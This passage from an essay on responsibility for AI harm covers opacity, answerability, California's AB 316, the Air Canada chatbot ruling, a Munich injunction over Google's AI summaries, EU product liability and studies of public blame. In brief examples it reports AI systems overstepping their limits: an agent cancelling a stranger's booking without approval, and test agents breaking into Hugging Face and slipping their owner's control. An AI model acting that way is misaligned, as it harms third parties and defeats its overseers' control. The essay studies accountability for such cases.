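(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

She could reasonably order another test on that basis, and she would be responsible for ordering it. So Baum and colleagues ask for too much if they mean that nobody can be responsible for relying on an unexplained recommendation. But an explanation could help her pick out the other 31% of cases. And if the hospital never told her how accurate the system is, the hospital deserves much of the blame for a mistake.

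### Whether anyone can still give reasons

Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2020 that responsibility involves the person affected as well as the person who acted. If a bank refuses someone a loan, she can ask for the reason, and an employee who can't give one fails her even if the decision was correct. On this view, opacity may remove answerability even when it doesn't change who is to blame.

The argument is right about one of the questions an affected person might ask. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list in Australia could ask why the agent removed them, and at present nobody could give a reliable answer. But the customer could also ask why the user let the agent act without approval, why the booking system accepted the cancellation, and what Anthropic's tests had shown about such shortcuts. These last three questions are about human choices, which the people who made them can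 be expected to explain without reading the model's weights.

For the loan applicant, however, the question about her own case may be the most important, because without a reason for the decision she has little chance of correcting it. If the bank tells her only that its system is 92% accurate, she can't tell whether her case is one of the 8% it gets wrong. If it tells her that it refused the loan because of an unpaid debt, she can show that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

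Current interpretation methods can't meet this need at scale. Suppose 1,000 people complained, tracing each answer took three hours, and a quarter of the attempts succeeded. The company would need 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work, and 750 people would still have no explanation. This estimate is optimistic, because researchers measured the tracing time and success rate on prompts much shorter than a loan file or an agent's log.

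### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard that critics set for AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. London gives the most weight to careful evidence that a treatment or diagnostic system is accurate and reliable for a particular purpose.

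A convincing explanation can be worse than none. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which seemed reasonable because irregular beats often come before sudden death. But when researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

London's reply works best for systems like the cancer detector, where the patient mainly wants a correct diagnosis and a doctor can justify relying on a system that did well in a proper trial. It works less well for the loan. Nobody fully understands how lithium works, but a doctor can still tell a patient why she prescribed it for him in particular, because she made that choice herself. When a bank uses a network to choose who gets a loan, nobody can explain the choice.

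The evidence for most AI systems is also weaker than the evidence for lithium. Lithium doesn't change, whereas a company may replace its model within months. London also asks for evidence about a particular task, but a general-purpose agent with its user's passwords isn't limited to one. He would have good reason to approve of a scan-reading system that had passed a trial and to object to the agent.

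### People who don't know their own reasons

Another reply to Coeckelbergh is that people can't see their own motives either. Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* that people usually learn what they think or want by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and many of those who didn't notice gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Šekrst and Geld compare such reports to the descriptions that language models produce of their own internal states.

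If we hold people answerable in spite of this, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. But people who ask for a reason often want a justification more than an accurate account of what went on in someone's mind. Suppose a manager says she turned an applicant down because he had only two years' experience. Others can judge whether that is a good reason. They can also hold her to it, and object if she hires someone with one year's experience the next day. They can do all this even if she is wrong about why she rejected him.

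People can therefore answer for decisions they made with an opaque system if they have good reasons of their own. A recruiter who reads the applications after the system has ranked them may have such reasons. A recruiter who rejects everybody below a certain rank has only the ranking, and if he makes up a reason for each rejection letter, he is doing what the participants did with the swapped photographs.

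Good reasons for individual decisions can still hide a bad pattern. A recruiter might give a respectable reason for every rejection while the hiring system ranks applicants with foreign names lower. Investigators can discover this without understanding the network, by submitting identical applications under different names. This test is easier to run on a model with fixed weights than on a human manager, who would remember the first application.

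### Deploying what one can't explain

One could reverse the first argument and say that opacity makes developers more blameworthy, because they chose to use something they couldn't explain. Gong (2025) proposes a similar rule for cases in which no one seems responsible. It assigns responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit from it personally.

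This explains why a company that sells an opaque agent is in a worse position than the technician whose vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars. But the rule is better for deciding who should pay than who deserves blame. A volunteer who recklessly gives away a dangerous agent expects no personal benefit, yet is no less at fault than a company that sells one. And a hospital that profits from a well-tested scan reader meets both conditions, even if using the reader was the best option for its patients.

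It is easier to fault someone for using an opaque system when a readable one would work as well. Some American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to help estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and its maker has kept the details secret. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. A court that relies on the secret score therefore leaves the defendant without an explanation and gets no more accurate a prediction.

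Large language models have no such readable substitute. *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) calls opacity "a design feature" of these models, but leaves open how much of it is due to physical reality and how much to a judgment about costs. Developers can't be blamed for the opacity to the extent that it is physical. They can still be blamed for using such a model where people have a right to reasons, or without the testing that would make up for the lack of an explanation.

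Better tools should also raise the standard we hold developers to. In 2020, a developer could hardly be blamed for missing a word like "manipulation" in a model's internal state, because nobody knew how to look for it. A company that has the Jacobian lens and doesn't use it before a risky release has a much weaker excuse. It would also be at fault if it used the lens, found nothing worrying, and treated that as proof of safety. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of this research.

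### Someone is to blame, but nobody knows who

Opacity can also make it hard to find the person at fault. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. A control misalignment is a mismatch between who has control and who ought to have it, similar to the control gaps that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks described. An epistemic responsibility gap is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame.

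Suppose a hospital chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose. The developer may have trained it on a mislabelled table, the hospital may have added a bad instruction, or the nurse may have phrased her question carelessly. If exactly one of them is at fault and each is equally likely, accusing any one of them has a two-in-three chance of being unjust. Someone deserves the blame here, unlike in Matthias's cases, but others don't yet know who.

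Simple experiments can narrow such a gap even if no one can read the weights. The hospital could remove its instruction and ask again, then rephrase the question. If the wrong dose still appears, the developer is more likely to be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when they changed the word "vodka" in the message to "champagne". The descriptions of its internal states suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original languages.

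Only Anthropic could have finished that investigation, because it had the weights and the training data. So the same gap can be open for the public but not for the company, and a company that deletes its logs or refuses to share them is at fault for keeping it open, whoever caused the original harm. Courts face this problem when they decide who has to prove what. In the fitness-class case, OpenClaw's code is public, but the user controls the agent's logs and Anthropic has the results of its own tests. The customer who lost the place would have to ask them for these records.

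## How law and the public assign responsibility for AI harm

When a court orders a company to pay for its chatbot's mistake, it holds the company responsible. How much this proves about who *is* responsible depends on whether we hold people responsible because they already are, or whether holding them responsible makes them so. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, find that this question underlies the whole debate about responsibility gaps.

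Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) put "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude at the centre of the philosophy of responsibility. On a common reading of the essay, our practice of reacting to each other in these ways makes people responsible. Philosophers had commonly assumed that being responsible comes first, and that it is right to blame someone because she acted with enough control and knowledge.

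An obvious objection is that toddlers wouldn't become blameworthy if most people started blaming them. Strawson's followers usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting, meaning that there is the right sort of reason to feel it. Oimann and Tollon give the example of a swimmer who mistakes a long brown piece of wood in the water for a snake. Her fear is reasonable but not fitting, because there is no snake. This answer helps, but it is hard to explain why resenting a toddler isn't fitting without mentioning what toddlers can't yet understand or control, and the older view started from those capacities.

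Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by whether their accounts of responsibility start from capacities or from practices. Sparrow starts from capacities and believes in responsibility gaps, while Coeckelbergh and Tigard start from practices and don't. None of the seven started from practices and still believed in gaps, which isn't surprising, because if our practices settle who is responsible, a gap is only a place where we haven't yet adjusted them. Laws and surveys about AI would then be close to direct evidence of who is responsible. If capacities come first, laws and surveys are clues, and only as reliable as the judgement of the people who produced them.

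### "The AI did it"

Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The rule, in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. The section defines AI broadly enough to cover a spam filter as well as an agent. The legislature passed it as AB 316, which became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

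AB 316 still lets defendants use any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and argue that someone else was at fault. The user in the fitness-class case could not have defended himself in a Californian court by saying that his agent cancelled the booking by itself, but he could have argued that nobody would have expected an agent to cancel a stranger's booking. Courts deciding whether someone was careless generally ask whether that person could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact event. Matthias's point about unpredictability therefore still has some use in court, but only where even the kind of harm was unforeseeable.

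The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written before the final vote, found no case in which a defendant had won with the autonomy defence, so the bill was a precaution. Its opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet, worried that courts would use the bill to exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. A late amendment clarified which defences and evidence remain available.

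### Air Canada's chatbot

The committee had one example of a company trying something like the autonomy defence. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page on the site which said the airline didn't accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied, and got nothing.

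In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

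The claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions is Rivers's summary of Air Canada's argument, but people often quote it as the airline's own words. The Senate committee and the security expert Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, both do this. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that this amounted "in effect" to treating the chatbot as a separate entity, and called it a remarkable submission.

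The Air Canada ruling has limited weight because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may have been repeating a sentence that an employee had written. The tribunal readily treated the chatbot as part of the company's website, but it didn't address whether the same reasoning applies when a trained system produces something nobody wrote.

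### Google's AI summaries

On 28 May 2026 a German court, the Munich Regional Court I, issued a preliminary injunction against Google over the AI-generated summaries that appear above its search results. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, someone had searched for a publisher's name and the German word for a scam. The summary began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to companies that trick people into paid subscriptions. None of the web pages it cited made that connection, and the first one listed didn't mention the publisher.

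German courts had long held search engines that merely list other people's pages liable only after someone had reported an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich court refused to extend this treatment to summaries that Google's system had composed. The court pointed out that the summaries had their own wording and structure and contained claims found in no source. It also reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have no adequate legal protection, because they couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the false statements.

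That last step is the responsibility-gap argument in reverse. Matthias inferred that nobody is responsible in cases like Google's, where nobody predicted the output. The court treated the prospect that nobody would be liable as a reason to hold Google liable. This would be a poor argument about blame, since wanting someone to blame doesn't make anyone blameworthy, but it is a reasonable argument about liability, because the law on reputation exists to give people like the publishers some protection.

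The court also gave the summary less protection as free speech, because it expressed nobody's conviction and was "the result of an algorithm". So the court treated the statement as Google's own, although no one at Google believed it or had read it. Löhr asks who owes the user the truth when a chatbot makes an assertion. Under this ruling, one answer is the company, because it is legally the speaker.

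One could blame Google for its own conduct. The publishers' lawyer complained on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. By then, Google could hardly say that the falsehood was unforeseeable. The court also noted that Google could have compared the summary with its sources.

The injunction is not final, and Google has announced that it will appeal, Security Management reports. In 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could be liable for such summaries, but it dismissed the claim because the summary in that case was not false. In a related case, a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Vetrugno sees the German rulings converging, but the law firm SKW Schwarz is more cautious and says the Munich decision and one other take different approaches.

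Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong AI summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number must be lower. Even so, Google can be sure that its system will hurt someone, though it can't know whom. Schneier also argues that excusing companies for their AI's mistakes would give them a financial reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with machines, since a human employee's mistakes would still cost them money.

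### Negligence and strict liability

Moffatt won by showing that Air Canada had been careless. The Munich publishers didn't need to show carelessness to get an order telling Google to stop. Whether a victim has to show carelessness makes a large practical difference when she wants compensation.

A rough test of negligence is whether a precaution the company skipped would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. Suppose an AI agent harms someone in one run out of 10,000, and each harm costs the victim $50,000, an average of $5 a run. A check that costs $1 a run would cut the risk to one in 25,000, and the average harm to $2 a run. The check would prevent $3 of harm for $1, so a company that skips it is negligent by this test.

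Once the check is in place, victims bear the remaining $2 of harm per run under a negligence rule, while the company bears it under strict liability. If the company earns only $1.50 per run after paying for the check, it will keep running the agent under a negligence rule, even though each run costs other people more than the company earns. Under strict liability, it will have to stop, make the agent safer, or charge customers enough to cover the harm.

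Under strict liability, victims also don't have to prove which precaution the company failed to take. That is very hard to prove when the company's own engineers can't explain why the system did what it did. However, a strict liability verdict doesn't establish whether the company was at fault.

Critics object that liability makes developers afraid to look for risks, and it can do so if courts make a company pay only for flaws it knew about, because a company that has found a flaw can no longer claim ignorance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $10 million of harm. Testing for the flaw costs $1 million and repairing it costs another $2 million, so a company that tests will spend $2 million on average. If it is liable only for known flaws, it pays nothing when it doesn't test, so it will prefer not to know. If it has to pay for the harm either way, skipping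 the test costs it $5 million on average, so it will prefer to test.

A negligence rule gives the same result as strict liability here if courts treat failing to test as negligent. The objection that liability discourages testing is therefore strong against rules that depend on what a company actually knew, but much weaker against liability in general. It keeps some force because a victim's lawyer could use a company's records of how often its agent cheats as evidence, so the company may test less or record less.

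### Defective software in Europe

The European Union will soon explicitly apply strict liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

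Under the new rules, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and an AI developer is a manufacturer. The victim has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Developers are therefore not liable for all the harm their products cause. For example, a program that misses one cancer in a hundred may not be defective if nobody could expect it to do better. Deciding whether a product is defective still involves deciding how much risk is acceptable, as does deciding whether a developer was blameworthy for taking a risk.

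Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. In the preamble, the lawmakers add that a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. This would apply to the maker of Matthias's robot pet, who couldn't escape liability by saying that the pet learned to gallop after the sale. A warning in the manual wouldn't be enough either, since listing every conceivable side effect doesn't make an unsafe product safe. Matthias and Sparrow, by contrast, both thought that a clear warning could pass responsibility to the user.

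A developer who can still update a product counts as controlling it. If software within the developer's control later makes the product defective, the developer can't use as a defence that it wasn't defective when sold. If a system's learning substantially changes its risks, it legally counts as a new product, and a new ten-year period for claims begins.

The rules on proof deal with opacity. Once a victim has made her claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex (the preamble mentions machine learning as an example), she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to understand. The company may then try to prove her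 wrong.

Suppose an AI system that controls a boiler may have caused a house fire, and the evidence makes a defect about 60% likely. A national court that normally required near-certainty would reject the claim, but under the new rule the owner might well win. The directive itself doesn't set percentages. The court would have decided who bears the loss even though nobody can find out what went wrong inside the network.

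If a defective component makes a product defective, the victim can claim full compensation from either the component's manufacturer or the product's, and the two manufacturers can divide the cost between themselves. This rule resembles Kiener's view that Carol and Dan each have to answer for the whole crash they caused together.

Liability doesn't require fault, but developers still have one defence that looks a lot like blameless ignorance. They aren't liable if the state of scientific knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company gains nothing by not looking. It isn't obvious how courts will apply this to trained networks. Nobody can find most flaws by reading the weights, but a few thousand more tests might reveal them. It would be odd to call such flaws undiscoverable, and doing so would let developers use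 opacity as an excuse again. The defence seems much stronger for a developer who trained a model on insecure code before anyone knew that this could make it malicious in general. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

The directive also covers only death, injury to body or mind, damage to property, and the loss of private data. Purely financial losses and discrimination don't count by themselves. So the child whom the robot pet knocked over could claim, but the executive stranded on the 34th floor could not. The same is true of the loan applicant whom a bank refused because of someone else's debt, the customer who lost a place on a waiting list, and Moffatt. Free, open-source software that people develop outside any business is exempt, although a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

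Victims of these other harms must rely on national law, under which they often have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make that easier but later withdrew it. Jahangir's interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) covers the gap this left. By late October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The new directive already covers exploding chargers, but false accusations and refused loans are harder cases.

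### Dogs, foxes and wolves

None of these rules works well if there is no company to sue. Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have looked for a model in medieval English animal law, which treated animals differently according to how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes their four categories:

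| | Someone is accountable | No one clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people copy and modify |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients doctors see first | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents, with no one in control |

Responsibility for harm by AI systems can be compared to responsibility for harm by animals. Some systems are like dogs, whose owners pay for the harm they do. This applies to both Pomeranians and pit bulls, though pit bulls need closer regulation. Other systems are like wild animals, which have no owner to hold responsible. People mostly tolerate foxes, but in medieval England they killed the wolves.

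The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide what an AI system is. A medieval villager could make his neighbour pay for a sheep killed by the neighbour's dog without settling whether the dog had free will. The proposal's weak point is the boundary between pit bulls, which have owners, and wolves, which don't. Farrar's example of something close to a wolf is the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI owned those agents and was running them in its own test, so they look much more like a pit bull that slipped its lead. If losing control of a system were enough to make it a wolf, owners could escape liability because they had failed to control their systems.

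The common law later developed a better rule. The owner of a dog was liable if he knew it was dangerous, but the keeper of a tiger was liable for any harm it did, however careful he had been and even if it escaped. If the law treated highly capable AI agents like tigers, whoever released one would still be liable for harm it did after escaping their control.

The fox category raises a similar problem. An open-source model does nothing until someone runs it, and that person is often easy to find. In the fitness-class case, the agent platform was open-source, but everyone involved knew whose agent it was. The categories therefore fit running agents better than the software they run on. So far they are an academic proposal that no legislature has adopted.

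### Whom people blame

Ordinary people are more willing than lawmakers to blame machines. In an experiment Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart published in 2021, 347 people read about an AI system that used a new fertiliser and risked poisoning people. Participants were more willing to say that the system knew about the risk when it was described as more sophisticated, and those who said so blamed it more. The results also suggested that people blame the human user less when the system is more sophisticated.

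In 2021 Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha published two experiments, with 200 people each, on decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same decision and expected both to justify it. But they gave humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as the duty to see that things go well. This suggests that "blame" in such studies may cover several things. A person who blames the AI may mean that it deserves resentment, or only that it was the cause, as one might blame the weather for a late train.

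In other experiments in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about cars that killed a pedestrian while a person and a computer shared the driving. If only one of the two made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. This is the pattern Elish called a moral crumple zone, and Awad and colleagues warned that juries may be too lenient on faulty automation.

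People can also be too easy on a company. In eight studies that Yochanan Bigman and colleagues published in 2022, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a person did. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attributed the weaker outrage to the algorithm's lack of prejudiced motives. But the company had still chosen the algorithm, and the women lost the jobs in both cases.

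All of these experiments used imaginary cases, and they took place before most people had any experience of AI agents acting on their behalf. Someone whose own agent has deleted her photographs may judge differently from someone reading about an imaginary case involving fertiliser. Across the experiments, though, the blame people assigned varied a good deal with how clever the machine seemed, who else had made a mistake, and whether they could imagine a bad motive.

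### Wanting someone to punish

In 2016 John Danaher predicted that robots would create a "retribution gap". According to Oimann and Tollon, he drew on psychological evidence that people are innate retributivists, meaning that they want someone to suffer for a serious harm. If a robot caused the harm, they may find no fitting target. Danaher has also argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

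Danaher's argument combines a claim about psychology with a claim about who deserves punishment, and experiments can test only the first. The most direct test is another study by Lima, published in 2021 with Cha, Chihyung Jeon and Kyung Sin Park. In two surveys of 3,559 people in total, participants wanted to punish automated agents that had done harm, even though they didn't credit the agents with mental states or think the punishment would work as retribution or as a deterrent. This is very close to the frustration Danaher had in mind.

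Kneer and Markus Christen tested the idea in 2024 with Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the machine responsible, and they partly excused the humans. Kneer and Christen concluded that people's wish for retribution conflicts with the idea that nobody is responsible.

People do seem to want someone punished when an AI causes harm, though Bigman's results suggest that this wish is weaker when they see no malice. Anyone who took a reckless risk deserves blame for it. A fitting target is missing only when the harm was a real accident, and even then people may punish the machine, which is pointless, or the nearest human, which is unjust.

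Steven Kraaijeveld replied to Danaher that the wish for retribution is a bad guide to who deserves blame, and that people can learn to control it. If he is right, an unsatisfied wish to punish is no more a moral problem than an unsatisfied wish for revenge on the sea after a shipwreck, but it can still be a practical one. For example, a hospital that tells a grieving family that no one was at fault needs to be able to show them why.

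### The sow of Falaise

In 1386 a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow hanged for killing a child. Medieval courts tried a number of animals, so holding animals responsible was for a time an official practice. Hardly anyone now believes the sow was guilty, and the natural explanation is that she couldn't have recognised a reason to leave the child alone. But she would have been guilty if such a practice were enough to make something responsible.

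Likewise, people's willingness to blame the fertiliser system doesn't make it a moral agent. Oimann and Tollon point out that experiments like these are most awkward for philosophers who base their accounts of responsibility on our practices, because they seem to have to take the blaming of robots seriously. They can say that the blame isn't fitting, but then they need to say what the machine lacks, which is the question that tests of reasons-responsiveness are meant to answer. Surveys are better evidence about other things, such as whether victims expect an explanation or whether juries are likely to be unfair to operators.

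Even on Strawson's view, a strict liability ruling is weak evidence about blame, because the judge who orders compensation isn't expressing resentment and has often been told by the legislature to ignore fault. Findings of negligence are better evidence. They come from people who have heard both sides and who apply a standard of care that courts have developed over many years in cases about carts, drugs and employees. Courts applying that standard don't usually find a defendant blameless just because she couldn't have predicted the particular accident. Their long agreement on this is a good reason to doubt Matthias's second premise, but it doesn't prove the premise false, since courts have been wrong about responsibility before. A legislature can also change the rules on liability quickly without changing who is to blame. If California repealed AB 316, a developer who had already released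 an agent recklessly would be no less to blame.
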